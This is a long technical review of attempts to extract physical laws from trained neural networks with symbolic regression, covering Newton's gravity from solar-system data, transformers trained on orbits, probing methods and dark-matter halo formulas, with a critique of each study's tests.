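| Random rotations of the data during training | Discourages forces that depend on direction, without forbidding them |
| Logarithms of distance and force, in spherical coordinates | Excludes nothing, but makes some laws easier to learn |

Newton's third law ties the numbers v to the masses. Suppose that in the data, body j gives body i an acceleration of GMⱼ/r². The force on i must then be vᵢGMⱼ/r², and the force on j must be vⱼGMᵢ/r². The third law requires these forces to be equal in size, so vᵢ/vⱼ = Mᵢ/Mⱼ. Without the third law, v could be any label that distinguishes the bodies, and the message function could learn to turn the labels into masses.

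Building in the second law is just as necessary. *Rediscovering Newton's Gravity and Solar System Properties Using Deep Learning* (Lemos, Jeffrey and colleagues, 2021), an earlier workshop paper, describes replacing the division by v with a second MLP. The network fitted the data about as well, but the learned numbers no longer resembled masses and the search did not recover Newton's law. The paper's explanation is that the second MLP can undo whatever the message function does to the masses. As in the simulations, an accurate network did not yield a readable law without the right structure. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), transformers without this structure, trained on orbits, yielded a different wrong law for each sample.

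The logarithms also helped because they make Newton's law linear. The logarithm of the force is log G + log M₁ + log M₂ − 2 log r, which is a linear function of the network's inputs because the network also stores each v as a logarithm. Any power law would benefit equally, but a force that depends on distance in a more complicated way would not.

These assumptions are safe for the solar system but fail elsewhere. Yu, Abdelaleem and colleagues (2023), in *Physics-tailored machine learning reveals unexpected physics in dusty plasmas*, studied charged specks of dust floating in a thin, electrified gas. Ions streaming past each speck leave a wake that pulls on its neighbours. As a result, the forces that two nearly identical specks at different heights exert on each other can differ by a factor of two, which a network with Newton's third law built in could not represent.

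It is harder to notice that a force is missing when the force involves three bodies at once. In *Recovering Irreducible Three-Body Interactions with Lagrangian Neural Networks*, Kalabalık, Çağlar and colleagues (2026) simulated atoms with such a force and a much stronger force between pairs. Their network could represent both, but it recovered the three-body force only when that force's effect exceeded the error in fitting the pair force. The network did not recover it at the strength found in a real noble gas, so fitting error can hide a small departure from a law even when the network is designed to allow for it.

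General relativity alters Mercury's acceleration by roughly one part in ten million, and the ephemerides include this small departure from Newton's law. The network's accelerations had a mean squared relative error of about 0.2 per cent on the validation data, which corresponds to a typical error of 4 or 5 per cent. At that accuracy, the relativistic correction to Newton's law is undetectable.

### The search

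For the search, Lemos and colleagues recorded the message function's output for 500 random pairs of bodies at random times outside the training data. PySR received the components of the displacement, the distance r and the two learned masses. It could use only addition, subtraction, multiplication and division, up to a complexity of 40. The best formula for the force was

F = −GM₁M₂**r**/r³,

where **r** is the displacement vector. This is Newton's law with the direction included. In the workshop version, the fitted G was 2.88×10⁻⁴ in units of solar masses, days and the Earth's distance from the Sun, about 3 per cent below the true 2.96×10⁻⁴.

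The search returned an exact inverse square partly because of the operators it was given. They could form r² or r³ by multiplication, but not r^2.1 or an exponential. If the message function had followed a slightly different power, the search would probably still have returned a whole-number exponent.

The 500 points may also have constrained the formula less than their number suggests. PySR minimised the squared error in the force, which without rescaling gives the strongest forces the most weight, and the paper mentions no rescaling. The force between the Sun and Jupiter is over six times stronger than any other in the dataset, and 500 random draws from 465 pairs would include it only about once. However, the weighting also helps by giving little weight to pairs that attract each other too weakly to affect the network's training. Most of the 465 pairs are like this, and the network's values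 for them mean little.

PySR tested over one hundred million candidate formulas, and Newton's law had the highest selection score. The paper shows the six best-scoring formulas and a more complex one that scored lower. Only two of the formulas in its comparison of orbits contain masses, so most of the runners-up were crude. A rival such as Newton's law with a small extra term would have been a stricter test.

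### Rolling out the orbits

With so many candidates, a good fit to 500 values is not enough. The authors therefore used each of the leading formulas to compute orbits for the three validation years, starting from the bodies' true positions and velocities. This procedure, called a rollout, computes the accelerations, moves every body forward by a short step, and repeats. A small error in the force changes the next position, which changes the next force, so errors that would be barely noticeable in a one-step test accumulate.

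Newton's law had the lowest rollout error of the candidates. Its error was also lower than that of the network it came from, whose orbits drifted away from the data after several months. The network had been trained only to predict the next half hour, and the search discarded small irregularities in its message function. The formula therefore describes the solar system better than the network does, but only approximates what the network computes.

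The rollouts are stronger evidence for a law than the fit to the message function, because they compare formulas with the motions themselves. But they cover a narrow range, since the same 31 bodies move along much the same orbits in the validation years as in the training years. The authors also used validation error to decide when to stop training, so the validation years were not fully independent of training, though this matters little for a formula with so few constants. A comet or a spacecraft would have been a better out-of-distribution test.

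The paper also claims that the formula, unlike the network, can model the dynamics of galaxies, but the experiment does not test this. Newton's law gives the wrong rotation speeds for galaxies when applied only to their visible stars and gas, which is one reason astronomers infer that dark matter exists.

### Refitting the masses

A rollout can fail because the formula is wrong or because the masses are wrong. To tell which, the researchers replaced the message function with the formula and trained the masses and G again. Refitting finds the values that work best with the formula, so if the orbits are still poor afterwards, the formula is wrong. With refitted masses, the extracted law performed as well as Newtonian gravity with the correct masses.

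The mean error in the masses fell from about 9.1 per cent to about 1.6 per cent. The paper does not say whether these are percentages of the masses or of their logarithms, but they are almost certainly the latter. The workshop paper lists the logarithms learned in the first stage, before any refitting, and their mean error works out at 10.5 per cent. The errors in the masses themselves were enormous for some bodies:

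| Body | True log₁₀ mass (Sun = 0) | Learned value | Error in the mass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jupiter | −3.02 | −3.03 | 2% too light |
| Triton | −7.97 | −7.97 | about 1% at most |
| Moon | −7.43 | −8.29 | 7 times too light |
| Venus | −5.61 | −9.60 | 10,000 times too light |
| Nereid | −10.81 | −7.52 | 2,000 times too heavy |
| Phoebe | −11.38 | −6.42 | 90,000 times too heavy |

The estimated mass of Phoebe, a small moon of Saturn, was greater than the true mass of Mars, and only 11 of the 30 estimated masses were within 10 per cent of the true values. For a body of 10⁻⁸ solar masses, typical of the list, an error of 9.1 per cent in the logarithm is a factor of five in the mass, and an error of 1.6 per cent is about a third. The refit was therefore a large improvement, but it did not bring the masses themselves to within 1.6 per cent.

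### Masses that the data cannot determine

The worst errors follow from the law itself. A body's own mass cancels out of its acceleration, as with the simulated 1/r² force, so its mass can be inferred only from the accelerations of other bodies.

Triton pulls on Neptune about 1.7 times as hard as the Sun does, so a wrong mass for Triton would spoil the prediction for Neptune. Venus has no moon whose motion would reveal its mass, and even at its closest to the Earth, it changes the Earth's acceleration by only about 3 parts in 100,000, far below the network's typical error. Training could therefore make Venus 10,000 times too light with almost no increase in the network's error. Statisticians call such a quantity unidentifiable because many values fit the data about equally well.

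To check this explanation, Lemos and colleagues measured each body's influence as the total gravitational potential (GM/r) it creates at all the other bodies, averaged over time. On logarithmic scales, the correlation between influence and error in the mass was −0.64, so more influential bodies tended to have better mass estimates. After the refit, the correlation was −0.87. It probably strengthened because replacing the message function with the formula removed errors that had affected all the first mass estimates, so weak influence explained more of the error that remained.

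When a law is extracted along with hidden quantities, the formula and those quantities need separate checks. A very inaccurate mass for Phoebe is not evidence against the formula, and predicting Venus's orbit accurately does not support the mass inferred for Venus.

### Seeds and discarded runs

The authors trained the network from ten random seeds and used the spread of the learned masses as a rough measure of uncertainty. Because training sometimes gets stuck, they restarted any run that ended with a validation loss above 0.5, about ten times the usual best value. The ten networks therefore include only runs that met this cutoff, and the paper does not report how many failed. The rule is fair, since it depends on prediction error and not on whether the run produced Newton's law.

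The authors acknowledge that the spread shows only where different runs stopped, so it is not a true error estimate. Comparing the seeds also gives more information about the masses than about the law. The paper does not report how many of the ten networks yielded the correct formula.

### If nobody had known the law

A researcher looking for an unknown law could still hold out data, repeat the training, roll out the orbits and refit the masses. They couldn't compare the learned masses with the true ones, or use Newtonian orbits with the correct masses as a benchmark. The correlation with influence would be unreliable, because influence is calculated from the true masses. With the learned masses, Phoebe would look influential. The researcher could instead change one mass at a time and see whether the predictions get worse.

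Refitting can also test a formula when no masses are known, as long as the same hidden quantity must account for several motions. If the search had returned an inverse-cube law, the mass of Jupiter inferred from Callisto's orbit would be about 4.5 times the mass inferred from Io's, because Callisto orbits about 4.5 times as far out. The correct law gives the same mass from both orbits. Lemos and colleagues fitted one mass per body to all the data at once, so such a conflict would appear only as poorly fitted orbits.

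Yu and colleagues had to rely on this sort of check because no established law covers their dust. Their model explained over 99 per cent of the variance in the specks' accelerations, but they point out that this tests only the sum of the forces, not each force. They therefore inferred every speck's mass twice, once from the drag of the surrounding gas and once from the forces between specks, and the two estimates agreed. They fitted a textbook formula to the forces between specks at equal height instead of searching for a new one. The fit showed systematic errors, so they treat the formula as only a good approximation.

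Choosing among the candidates would also be harder. Lemos and colleagues concede that complexity, accuracy and score could be defined in other ways. They do not claim that PySR finds the one perfect equation, and they recommend treating its output as a shortlist for further experiments. In their case, the formula with the highest score also produced the most accurate orbits, so the choice didn't rest on the score alone, and someone who didn't know Newton's law could have seen that the two measures agreed.

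## Formulas that change with the sample: transformers trained on orbits

For *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Keyon Vafa and three colleagues trained a transformer on orbits. It had none of Newton's mechanics built in, unlike the graph network that returned Newton's law, which had much of it. The formula fitted to the transformer's force predictions was wrong in all five samples and different in each.

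### Accurate orbits

Vafa and colleagues simulated 10 million solar systems, each with one star and up to ten planets, and recorded the positions at intervals of a week or six months. The planets don't pull on one another, so each follows a fixed ellipse. The researchers divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, treating positions like words in a vocabulary, and trained a transformer with 109 million weights to predict the next position.

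On solar systems it had not seen, the network's predictions had an R² above 0.9999. A high score is easy to get here because a planet moves only a little between observations. Judging by the errors listed in the paper, repeating the last position would score about 0.998, measured against each orbit's average position. The network's advantage is clearer 100 steps ahead, where its squared error was about a thousand times smaller than that of repeating the last position.

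### Five samples, five laws

The network was then fine-tuned (trained further from its existing weights) to predict the strength of the force between a star and a single planet. The training set covered 9,000 such systems and the test set another 1,000.

The test was easy. The training set included the correct force at two moments from every test orbit. Since the masses don't change along an orbit, the network only had to learn how the force varies with distance. The researchers also kept only the 5,000 test points that most resembled the training data.

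They then gave PySR 1,000 of the predictions, along with the true distance r, the planet's mass m₁ and the star's mass m₂. The search could use addition, multiplication, reciprocals, sines, cosines and exponentials up to a complexity of 20, about twice what Newton's law needs. They ran it on five random samples, which they call galaxies. Two of the results were

F ∝ (sin(1/sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45) / (1/r + m₂)

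and

F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)).

The first formula leaves out the planet's mass. Apart from its oscillations, it makes the force grow with distance and shrink as the star gets heavier. The second leaves out distance, as do two of the remaining three. If m₁ is in solar masses, m₁ never exceeds 0.001 in these simulations, so the second formula is practically constant.

A second transformer, trained on pairs of bodies with similar masses, yielded m₁/eʳ. This formula is also wrong, although the force in it correctly weakens with distance.

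### The oracle control

To test whether the search itself was at fault, the researchers repeated the procedure on a model that had the right information, which they call an oracle. For each test point, the oracle finds the two training points with the most similar true masses, positions and velocities, and predicts from their forces. The oracle is a lookup table and contains no formula, but PySR recovered Newton's law from its predictions on all five samples. The operators, the search length and the 1,000 points were therefore sufficient to find the law when the predictions followed it.

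The control does not rule out that the network's predictions were too inaccurate for any search to recover a law from them. The oracle's predictions are probably close to the truth, because they come from correct forces in very similar situations. A stricter control would add errors as large as the network's to Newton's law and run the search on the result. If that search also failed, the strange formulas would show only that the network's predictions were inaccurate.

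The differences between the five formulas are good evidence that none of them is the network's law, but they don't fully support Vafa and colleagues' conclusion that the transformer behaves as if it constructs a different law for each sample. The same fine-tuned network made all the predictions, and all five samples were drawn at random from the same test set. Even if the network used one rule for heavy stars and another for light ones, every sample would contain about the same mixture of the two. The differences must therefore come from the sampling and the search.

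### Outputs and activations

The force laws from graph networks came from a component inside the network. Here the researchers fine-tuned a transformer to predict force, which it had never output before, and fitted formulas to its final outputs. The wrong formulas are evidence about how the fine-tuned network predicts force, but they provide little evidence about how the original network predicts positions or whether its activations contain the force.

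The paper's broader argument rests on another fine-tuning experiment. The researchers fine-tuned 100 copies of the network, each on 100 examples of a different simple function of the masses, positions and velocities. A network that relied on those quantities should give similar answers for orbits in similar states, but this one often didn't.

Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *The Observer Effect in World Models*, object that fine-tuning destroys what it is supposed to measure. They repeated the orbit experiment but left the trained weights unchanged. Instead, they used a linear probe, which is a weighted sum of a layer's activations fitted to a chosen quantity. On 50 test sets with unfamiliar conditions, the probe's output correlated with the true force at 0.91. After full fine-tuning, the network's predictions correlated with the force at 0.05.

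Their explanation is that fine-tuning on narrow data erased information about speed and distance, citing a fine-tuning set in which the star's mass is always 1. That set belongs to a separate experiment by Vafa and colleagues on our own solar system. The five formulas came from a network fine-tuned on thousands of systems with varied stars, so narrow data is a less convincing explanation for them.

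Internò and colleagues also searched for a formula in the probe's output. They selected 0.1/r² plus a leftover sine term, without the product of the masses. They count this as recovering the inverse-square law, which seems generous. In another candidate on their list, 1/(1/r + 1.16), the force grows with distance. They had also fitted the probe to true forces, so some resemblance to 1/r² could come from the fitting. They don't report whether a second sample gives the same formula.

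### "From Kepler to Newton"

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) accept that the original transformer failed to learn Newton's law and investigate why. They propose three inductive biases, which are assumptions that steer a network towards some solutions over others.

The first is spatial smoothness. With 7,000 bins, the network starts with no information about which bins are neighbours. In the original network, a linear probe of the bin vectors recovered the coordinates with an R² of only 0.86. Liu and colleagues call this a deal breaker for learning gravity, since the force depends on distance. But the same network predicted positions almost perfectly, so it must have contained the information in some form that a linear probe couldn't recover. They remedy the problem by using fewer bins or feeding in the coordinates as ordinary numbers.

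Errors accumulate faster in rollouts with ordinary numbers than with bins. The second bias, stability, comes from adding random noise to the past positions during training. With the noise level and the number of bins both tuned, networks using ordinary numbers predicted better than those using bins at every training set size tested.

The third is temporal locality: the network sees only the last two positions. Under Newton's mechanics, these are enough. For a short time step Δt,

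next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + (Δt)² × acceleration,

and the acceleration depends only on the current position. A network that sees 100 positions has another option, which is to work out the ellipse and continue along it, much as Kepler described orbits before Newton explained them.

Liu and colleagues applied linear probes throughout each network to see which method it used, and reported the best R² for each quantity. The ellipse measures were the lengths of its two axes and a vector giving its orientation and elongation.

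| Positions the network sees | Force | Ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

Intermediate lengths gave intermediate scores. The networks given more positions also predicted orbits more accurately, so picking the most accurate network would have meant picking one in which the force is harder to read.

Both descriptions are valid. A single planet orbiting a fixed star follows an ellipse, and so did every planet in the original training data, so the network did not need to compute a force. Planets that noticeably disturbed one another would be a better test, because their orbits would not be exact ellipses.

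### What the probes can show

Liu and colleagues did not search for a formula. They acknowledge that their probes don't produce Newton's equations and that a researcher must already know which quantities to look for. Their simulations also use a single value for the star's gravity, so the results don't show whether a network could learn how force depends on mass.

Part of the 0.999 may also follow almost automatically from accurate prediction. The equation above can be rearranged to give the acceleration as a weighted sum of three positions. If a network predicts the next position accurately and its activations still contain the two positions it was given, a linear probe can recover the components of the force from those activations, at least for short time steps. This would work however the network made its prediction.

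A probe can also find a quantity that the network doesn't use. Darade and Thorat (2026), in *Represented Is Not Computed*, trained transformers to find digit D of a number N written in base B. The textbook method first computes N/Bᴰ, and a probe at the position of D in the prompt recovered this quotient with an R² of 0.96. The researchers then replaced what the answer positions read from the D position with values from another prompt. Values from a prompt with a different N never changed the answer, though they should have if the answer positions were using the quotient. Values from a prompt with a different D produced that prompt's answer 99.84 per cent of the time, so the answer positions were reading D rather than the quotient.

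The way a probe is fitted can also affect whether its directions control the network's output. In a small transformer studied by Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026) in *Pretty Linear Liars*, ordinary least squares gave the probe with the smallest error, but changing the activations along that probe's directions barely affected the output. Least squares can put large weights on directions in which the activations hardly vary. Adding a penalty on large weights produced a probe whose directions did control the output. Internò and colleagues used such a penalty, but the formula Liu and colleagues give for their coordinate probe has none. Neither group tested whether changing the activations changed the predicted orbits.

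The reply uses different networks, simpler data and a different test, so it qualifies the earlier result without contradicting it. It suggests that the failure had to do with the bins and the long context, not with transformers in general. A stronger reply would take the force values from a network that sees two positions, search for a formula in several samples, and get 1/r² each time.

*Where Structure Enters a World Model* (2026) gives some further evidence that structure helps. Christou, Kar and colleagues trained a nearly identical transformer on 100,000 orbits and fine-tuned it with 25 known forces per orbit. They measured the cosine of the angle between the predicted and true forces, which is 1 when the directions match. The plain network averaged 0.337. A version that used positions relative to the star, and had an extra training objective for how its activations change over time,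 averaged 0.544, which is still poor because it corresponds to an angle of 57 degrees. The comparison used one training seed, and they did not extract a formula.

### Repeating the test on other formulas

Anyone with the recorded values behind a formula can repeat the five-sample test by dividing the values into non-overlapping samples and running the same search on each. Random samples show whether the search result is stable. Checking whether one formula covers all conditions calls for samples chosen to differ, for example with heavy stars in one and light stars in another.

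The next step is to compare the functional forms. Small differences in the constants are expected. It matters more whether the formulas contain the same variables, whether the force rises or falls with each one, and how the force behaves at very large and very small values. Two formulas can look different and still give nearly the same numbers, so it also helps to score each formula on the samples it wasn't fitted to.

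| Fit to own sample | Fit to other samples | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Good | Good | The formulas are nearly equivalent over this range |
| Good | Poor | The search fitted accidents of each sample |
| Poor | Poor | The search found no formula that describes the values |

Vafa and colleagues don't report the errors of their five formulas, so readers can't be sure which row applies. The last row is the most likely, because formulas this short can't easily fit chance patterns in 1,000 points.

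The final step is to run the same search on a model known to hold the law, as a control. When the law is unknown, a researcher can substitute a made-up law of similar length in the same variables, calculate its values at the recorded inputs, add errors as large as those the extracted formula leaves, and run the search with the same settings. If the search can't recover the made-up law, its failure to find a consistent formula in the network's values is not evidence that the network lacks one.

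## Dark-matter formulas with no known answer

For the force laws and for gravity, researchers could compare the extracted formula with the correct one. Cranmer and colleagues also tried their method on a cosmology problem with no known formula, which was to predict how much matter surrounds a clump of dark matter by using data on the other clumps nearby. Three years later, another group extracted a formula for the proportion of matter in the universe. Because neither formula can be compared with a known answer, researchers have to judge each by whether it beats simpler formulas and whether it works on data unlike those it came from.

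### Halos and overdensity

Dark matter makes up about 85 per cent of all matter, but astronomers detect it only through its gravity. It gathers in clumps called halos, which pull in ordinary gas, and the gas forms stars and galaxies. The overdensity δ measures how crowded a halo's surroundings are:

δ = (ρ − ρ̄) / ρ̄,

where ρ is the local density and ρ̄ the average density. An overdensity of 0 means average surroundings, 1 means twice the average density, and −1 means empty space.

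The data came from one simulation in Quijote, a public collection of simulations that follow dark matter as it moves under gravity. At the final time step, which represents the present day, the simulation contained 215,854 halos, each with a mass, a position and a velocity. Cranmer and colleagues calculated the overdensity at the centre of every halo, smoothed over its surroundings. They give the smoothing radius as 20 distance units of about three million light-years each.

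They then linked all halos less than 50 units apart, which produced 30,437,218 one-way links, or 141 neighbours per halo. The paper gives the average as 71, which is about the figure you get if you count each pair once.

### From one message number to a formula

An L1 graph network was trained to predict each halo's overdensity from its own properties and those of its neighbours. After training, one of the 100 numbers in each message had a standard deviation of about 0.01 and the rest were below 0.00000001, so each message was in effect a single number. The L1 penalty was useful because, unlike with forces, nobody knew beforehand how long the messages should be.

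The extraction took two searches. One fitted a formula to the message number for random pairs of halos. The other fitted a formula to the node function, whose output here is the predicted overdensity. Substituting the first formula into the second gave

δ̂ᵢ = C₁ + eᵢ / (C₂ + C₃Mᵢ),

eᵢ = Σⱼ (C₄ + Mⱼ) / (C₅ + (C₆rᵢⱼ)^C₇).

Here δ̂ᵢ is the predicted overdensity of halo i, Mᵢ is its mass, Mⱼ is the mass of a neighbour, and rᵢⱼ is the distance between them. Each search adds some error, so only the form of the formula was kept from the network, and the constants were fitted again directly to the simulated overdensities in the training data. This gave C₁ = −0.156, C₂ = 3.80, C₃ = 0.0809, C₄ = 0.438, C₅ = 7.06, C₆ = 15.5 and C₇ = 20.3.

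They repeated the whole procedure without masses, since they regard velocities as the most direct information that observations provide. The result was

δ̂ᵢ = C₁ + eᵢ / (C₂ + C₃eᵢ|vᵢ|),

eᵢ = Σⱼ (C₄ + |vᵢ − vⱼ|) / (C₅ + (C₆rᵢⱼ)^C₇),

where vᵢ and vⱼ are the velocities. The constants are −0.199, 1.31, 0.027, 1.54, 50.165, 18.94 and 13.21, in the same order.

### How much the new formulas gain

For comparison, the paper gives a formula of the kind a cosmologist might design by hand. It adds up the masses of all neighbours within 20 units, multiplies the total by C₂ + C₃Mᵢ, and adds C₁. The errors below are average absolute differences from the true overdensity.

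| Formula | Uses | Fitted constants | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | nothing | 1 | 0.421 |
| Hand-designed | masses, positions | 3 | 0.121 |
| New, without mass | velocities, positions | 7 | 0.120 |
| New, with mass | masses, positions | 7 | 0.0882 |

The new formula that includes mass has an error 27 per cent lower than that of the hand-designed formula. Compared with the constant, the hand-designed formula reduces the error by 71 per cent and the new one by 79 per cent.

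With so many halos, four extra constants can't produce a gain of this size by fitting noise. (Only six of the seven constants are independent, because dividing every term of the sum by C₅ lets C₂ and C₃ absorb it.) But the comparison is uneven, because the hand-designed formula had less freedom. Its cutoff was fixed at 20 units, its edge was perfectly sharp, and each neighbour's weight was exactly proportional to its mass. A researcher who relaxed those three choices and refitted would have something very close to the new formula without training a network. The paper doesn't report such a fit, so the gain may come mostly from a few extra adjustments that anyone could have tried. The NeurIPS meta-reviewer of the paper by Cranmer and colleagues asked for a similar check, a baseline that used symbolic regression alone. The published paper includes one for a force law but not for the halos.

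The formula without mass has the same accuracy as the hand-designed one. Reaching that accuracy without masses would be useful if the velocities are responsible. The authors think they are, arguing that heavier objects accelerate their neighbours to higher speeds, so relative speed can stand in for mass. But the constant C₄ in the numerator gives every neighbour some weight whatever its speed, so part of the formula counts the nearby halos. The paper doesn't compare the formula with a plain count that has its own fitted constants, which would show how much the velocities add.

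### What the constants mean

Cranmer and colleagues explain the sum over neighbours by saying that closer halos should have more influence. The fitted constants describe something different. In both formulas, a neighbour's weight depends on distance through

1 / (C₅ + (C₆r)^C₇).

This falls to half its maximum where (C₆r)^C₇ equals C₅, which is at the distance

r½ = C₅^(1/C₇) / C₆.

This calculation isn't in the paper, but it is easy to do from the printed constants. The last row below uses a third set of constants, which the authors fitted to only 80 per cent of the halos.

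| Formula | Exponent C₇ | Half-weight distance | Weight falls from 90% to 10% between |
|---|---|---|---|
| With mass | 20.3 | 0.0710 | 0.064 and 0.079 |
| Without mass | 13.21 | 0.0710 | 0.060 and 0.084 |
| With mass, 80% of halos | 21.3 | 0.0707 | 0.064 and 0.078 |

Because the exponents are so large, a neighbour's weight hardly changes with distance inside the cutoff r½ and falls sharply to almost zero beyond it. In the formula with mass, a neighbour at half of r½ has almost full weight, and one at twice r½ has less than a millionth of that. The formula therefore does nearly the same thing as the hand-designed one, which adds up the mass inside a sphere.

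The half-weight distances in the two formulas agree to within half a per cent, even though the constants that determine them differ greatly. C₅, for example, is about 7 in one formula and 50 in the other. The individual values of C₅, C₆ and C₇ therefore mean little, but the agreement between the distances they jointly produce is good evidence that the cutoff is a property of the data and not an accident of the search.

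The smoothing radius is an obvious possible cause of the cutoff. If each overdensity is an average over a sphere of 20 units, only halos inside the sphere contribute to it directly. A formula that predicts the average would then need a cutoff at about 20 units, and that cutoff would result from the averaging rather than from anything about dark matter.

Confirming this requires the units of the fitted distances, which the paper does not state. They can't be the units of three million light-years, because 0.071 of those is only about 200,000 light-years. Hardly any halos would have a neighbour that close, so the sum would be almost zero everywhere. The positions must therefore have been rescaled. If 0.071 stands for 20 units, the divisor was about 280, but nothing in the paper supports that number over others. The cutoff should at least lie below 50 units, since the network had no links longer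 than that. The data-preparation code could settle the matter, as could repeating the experiment with a smoothing radius of 10 units, which should halve the cutoff if the suspicion is right.

The halo's own mass has opposite effects in the two formulas. In the hand-designed formula, the fitted C₃ is positive and multiplies the neighbours' total (C₂ is 0.0529 and C₃ is 0.000927), so a heavier halo gets a higher predicted overdensity for the same neighbours. In the new formula, the mass is in the denominator, so a heavier halo gets a lower one. For a halo of mass 10 in the fitted units, the neighbours' contribution rises by about 18 per cent in the first formula and falls by about the same percentage in the second, assuming that both use the same mass units.

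The paper says that the new formula captures the well-known tendency of heavy halos to lie in dense regions. The formula can still produce this pattern, because heavy halos have more and heavier neighbours, but the term in Mᵢ works against it. The sum also leaves out the halo's own mass, which one would expect to add to the density at its centre. For a halo with no neighbours inside the cutoff, the formula predicts −0.156 whatever the halo's mass. The paper describes some features of the formula as unclear and leaves their interpretation to a later study, which should make the opposite sign one of the first things it examines.

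### Withholding the densest regions

In the paper's most interesting test, the authors left out halos with an overdensity above 1, about 20 per cent of the total. They trained a new network on the rest and again extracted a formula, which had the same form as the first. They fitted its constants without the withheld halos, then compared the formula with the network on both groups.

| | Error on training halos | Error on withheld halos |
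|---|---|---|
| Network | 0.0634 | 0.142 |
| Formula | 0.0811 | 0.0892 |

The network's error more than doubled on the withheld halos, while the formula's rose by 10 per cent. This out-of-distribution test is more demanding than any test of the force laws in the same paper. It also showed that a second network, trained on different (though overlapping) data, led to the same form with nearly the same constants. The wrong force formulas from the transformers trained on orbits lacked this stability.

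The formula has an advantage over the network because, for a halo of a given mass, its prediction is a straight-line function of the sum over neighbours. A straight line fitted to moderately crowded regions will also work in very crowded ones if the true relationship is close to straight, whereas nothing constrains a network to continue in a straight line at the right slope. But the hand-designed formula is also a straight line in its own sum, so it might have passed the test just as well. The paper doesn't report that formula's error on the withheld halos, which would show whether the extracted formula generalises unusually well or whether any simple formula would do.

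On the training halos, the formula's error is 28 per cent higher than the network's. Either the network computes something useful that the formula leaves out, or it has partly memorised its training examples. Errors on held-out halos with overdensities below 1 would distinguish these explanations, but the paper doesn't report them.

Weighting the formula's two errors by the share of halos in each group gives an overall error of about 0.083, but the same formula with constants fitted to all the halos has a reported error of 0.0882. This is odd, because the two sets of constants are nearly identical and more data should not have made the error worse. The errors may have been measured on different subsets of halos. Since errors in this paper can differ by 0.005 without a change in the formula, the gap of 0.001 between the formula without mass and the hand-designed one is too small to show which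 is better.

All these tests used halos from one simulation at one moment. The formula was not tried on a second simulation, a universe with a different amount of matter, an earlier time or real observations, and any of these might change its constants or form. The paper lists the candidate formulas for two of the force laws but not for dark matter, so a reader can't see how close the runners-up came. Its conclusion calls the result "a new law for cosmological dark matter", but a more modest description would be a good summary of one simulation, with the same form obtained from two networks.

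### An equation for the amount of matter

Shao, de Santi and colleagues tackled a different problem in *A Universal Equation to Predict Ωm from Halo and Galaxy Catalogs* (2023) and tested their formula much more widely. They wanted to estimate Ωm, the share of the universe's energy density that consists of matter, from a catalogue of the positions and speeds of halos in a box roughly 120 million light-years across. Ωm affects how fast structures grow and how quickly halos move.

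They knew the correct Ωm for each box because they had simulated it, but nobody knew a formula for calculating Ωm from a catalogue. They trained the network on 1,000 simulations run with a program called Gadget, with Ωm ranging from 0.1 to 0.5. They made ten catalogues from each simulation, each with a different minimum halo mass, so that the network could not rely on the number of halos alone.

The network linked halos less than 1.35 h⁻¹ megaparsecs apart (about six million light-years), a distance chosen by tuning. Each message and each halo was limited to two numbers, to keep the number of formulas small. The message function received the speeds of the two halos, their distance and two angles. The node function combined a halo's speed with its summed messages. A final MLP added up the results over all halos and returned an estimate of Ωm, with a margin of error. The average error was about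 6.4 per cent, compared with 5.6 per cent for an earlier, larger network, so the restriction reduced accuracy only slightly. Always answering 0.3, the middle of the range, would give an error of about 44 per cent.

PySR then searched for five formulas: two for the messages, two for the node function and one for the final estimate. The "universal equation" of the title consists of these five formulas chained together and contains 24 fitted constants. The margin of error still comes from a network.

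### Editing the formula by hand

The authors did not publish the search's output as their main result. They changed both message formulas first. In these formulas v is a halo's speed in standardised form,

v = (speed − 189 km/s) / s,

where 189 km/s is the average speed in the training data and s is the standard deviation, 129 km/s. (The paper writes δ for s.) The distance between the halos as a fraction of the maximum is γ, and β is the cosine of an angle. The search found

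e₁ = 1.32|1.05vᵢ − vⱼ + 0.21| − 0.12vⱼ − 0.12(γ + β − 1.73),

e₂ = |1.53(vᵢ − 1.06vⱼ) + 0.45| + 1.93(vᵢ − 1.02vⱼ) + 0.55.

The edited versions are

e₁ = 1.32|vᵢ − vⱼ + 0.21| + 0.12(vᵢ − vⱼ) − 0.12(γ + β − 1.73),

e₂ = |1.62(vᵢ − vⱼ) + 0.45| + 1.98(vᵢ − vⱼ) + 0.55.

Speeds now enter only as the difference vᵢ − vⱼ. The paper argues that a halo and its neighbour should count equally, that the change makes the formulas easier to interpret, and that cosmologists already know that statistics of relative velocities depend on Ωm. Most of the changes are small, since factors such as 1.05 and 1.02 were already close to 1. The exception is the term 0.12vᵢ in e₁, which the search had not found.

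The error on Gadget test data fell from about 7.1 per cent to about 6.7 per cent. Shao and colleagues suggest that the imposed symmetry may be an important constraint. This is plausible, but two other constants also changed, from 1.53 to 1.62 and from 1.93 to 1.98, and retuning them may have produced some or all of the gain. Refitting the constants of the unedited formula in the same way would separate the two effects.

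A more accurate estimate of Ωm also doesn't make the edited formula a better description of the network. A replacement test measures how well the formulas describe the network, and the reported errors are 0.028 and 0.035 for the original formulas and 0.03 and 0.04 for the edited ones. The errors for the edited formulas are given to fewer decimal places and equal the original errors after rounding, so the edit may have brought the formulas closer to the network or moved them further away.

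The physical argument also has gaps. The edited formulas use the difference in speed between two halos, but the statistics that cosmologists use depend on relative velocity. Two halos moving at 200 km/s in opposite directions have a relative velocity of 400 km/s but no difference in speed. The formulas also treat the two halos differently. If the receiving halo is faster by one standard deviation, e₂ is 4.60, and if it is slower by the same amount, e₂ is −0.26. Plotted against the difference in speed, e₂ is two straight lines that meet at a corner, with slopes of 3.6 and 0.36. Many networks are built from units with this kind of bend, so the shape may come from the network's design and not from physics.

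The edit also kept the angle β, which compares the direction from one halo to the other with the direction from the centre of all the halos. The simulated boxes have no real centre, because a halo that leaves through one face returns through the opposite one. A law of nature should therefore not depend on β, which was as good a reason to delete the β term as the reason behind the edit. The paper instead interprets β as information about the shape of large structures.

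The researchers also tried giving PySR the sums and differences of the speeds as inputs, but had trouble getting accurate formulas from it. Yet the edited formulas are short, accurate and made of differences, so the search evidently missed formulas it could have found. Its failure to return a symmetric formula was therefore weak evidence that the network had not learned one.

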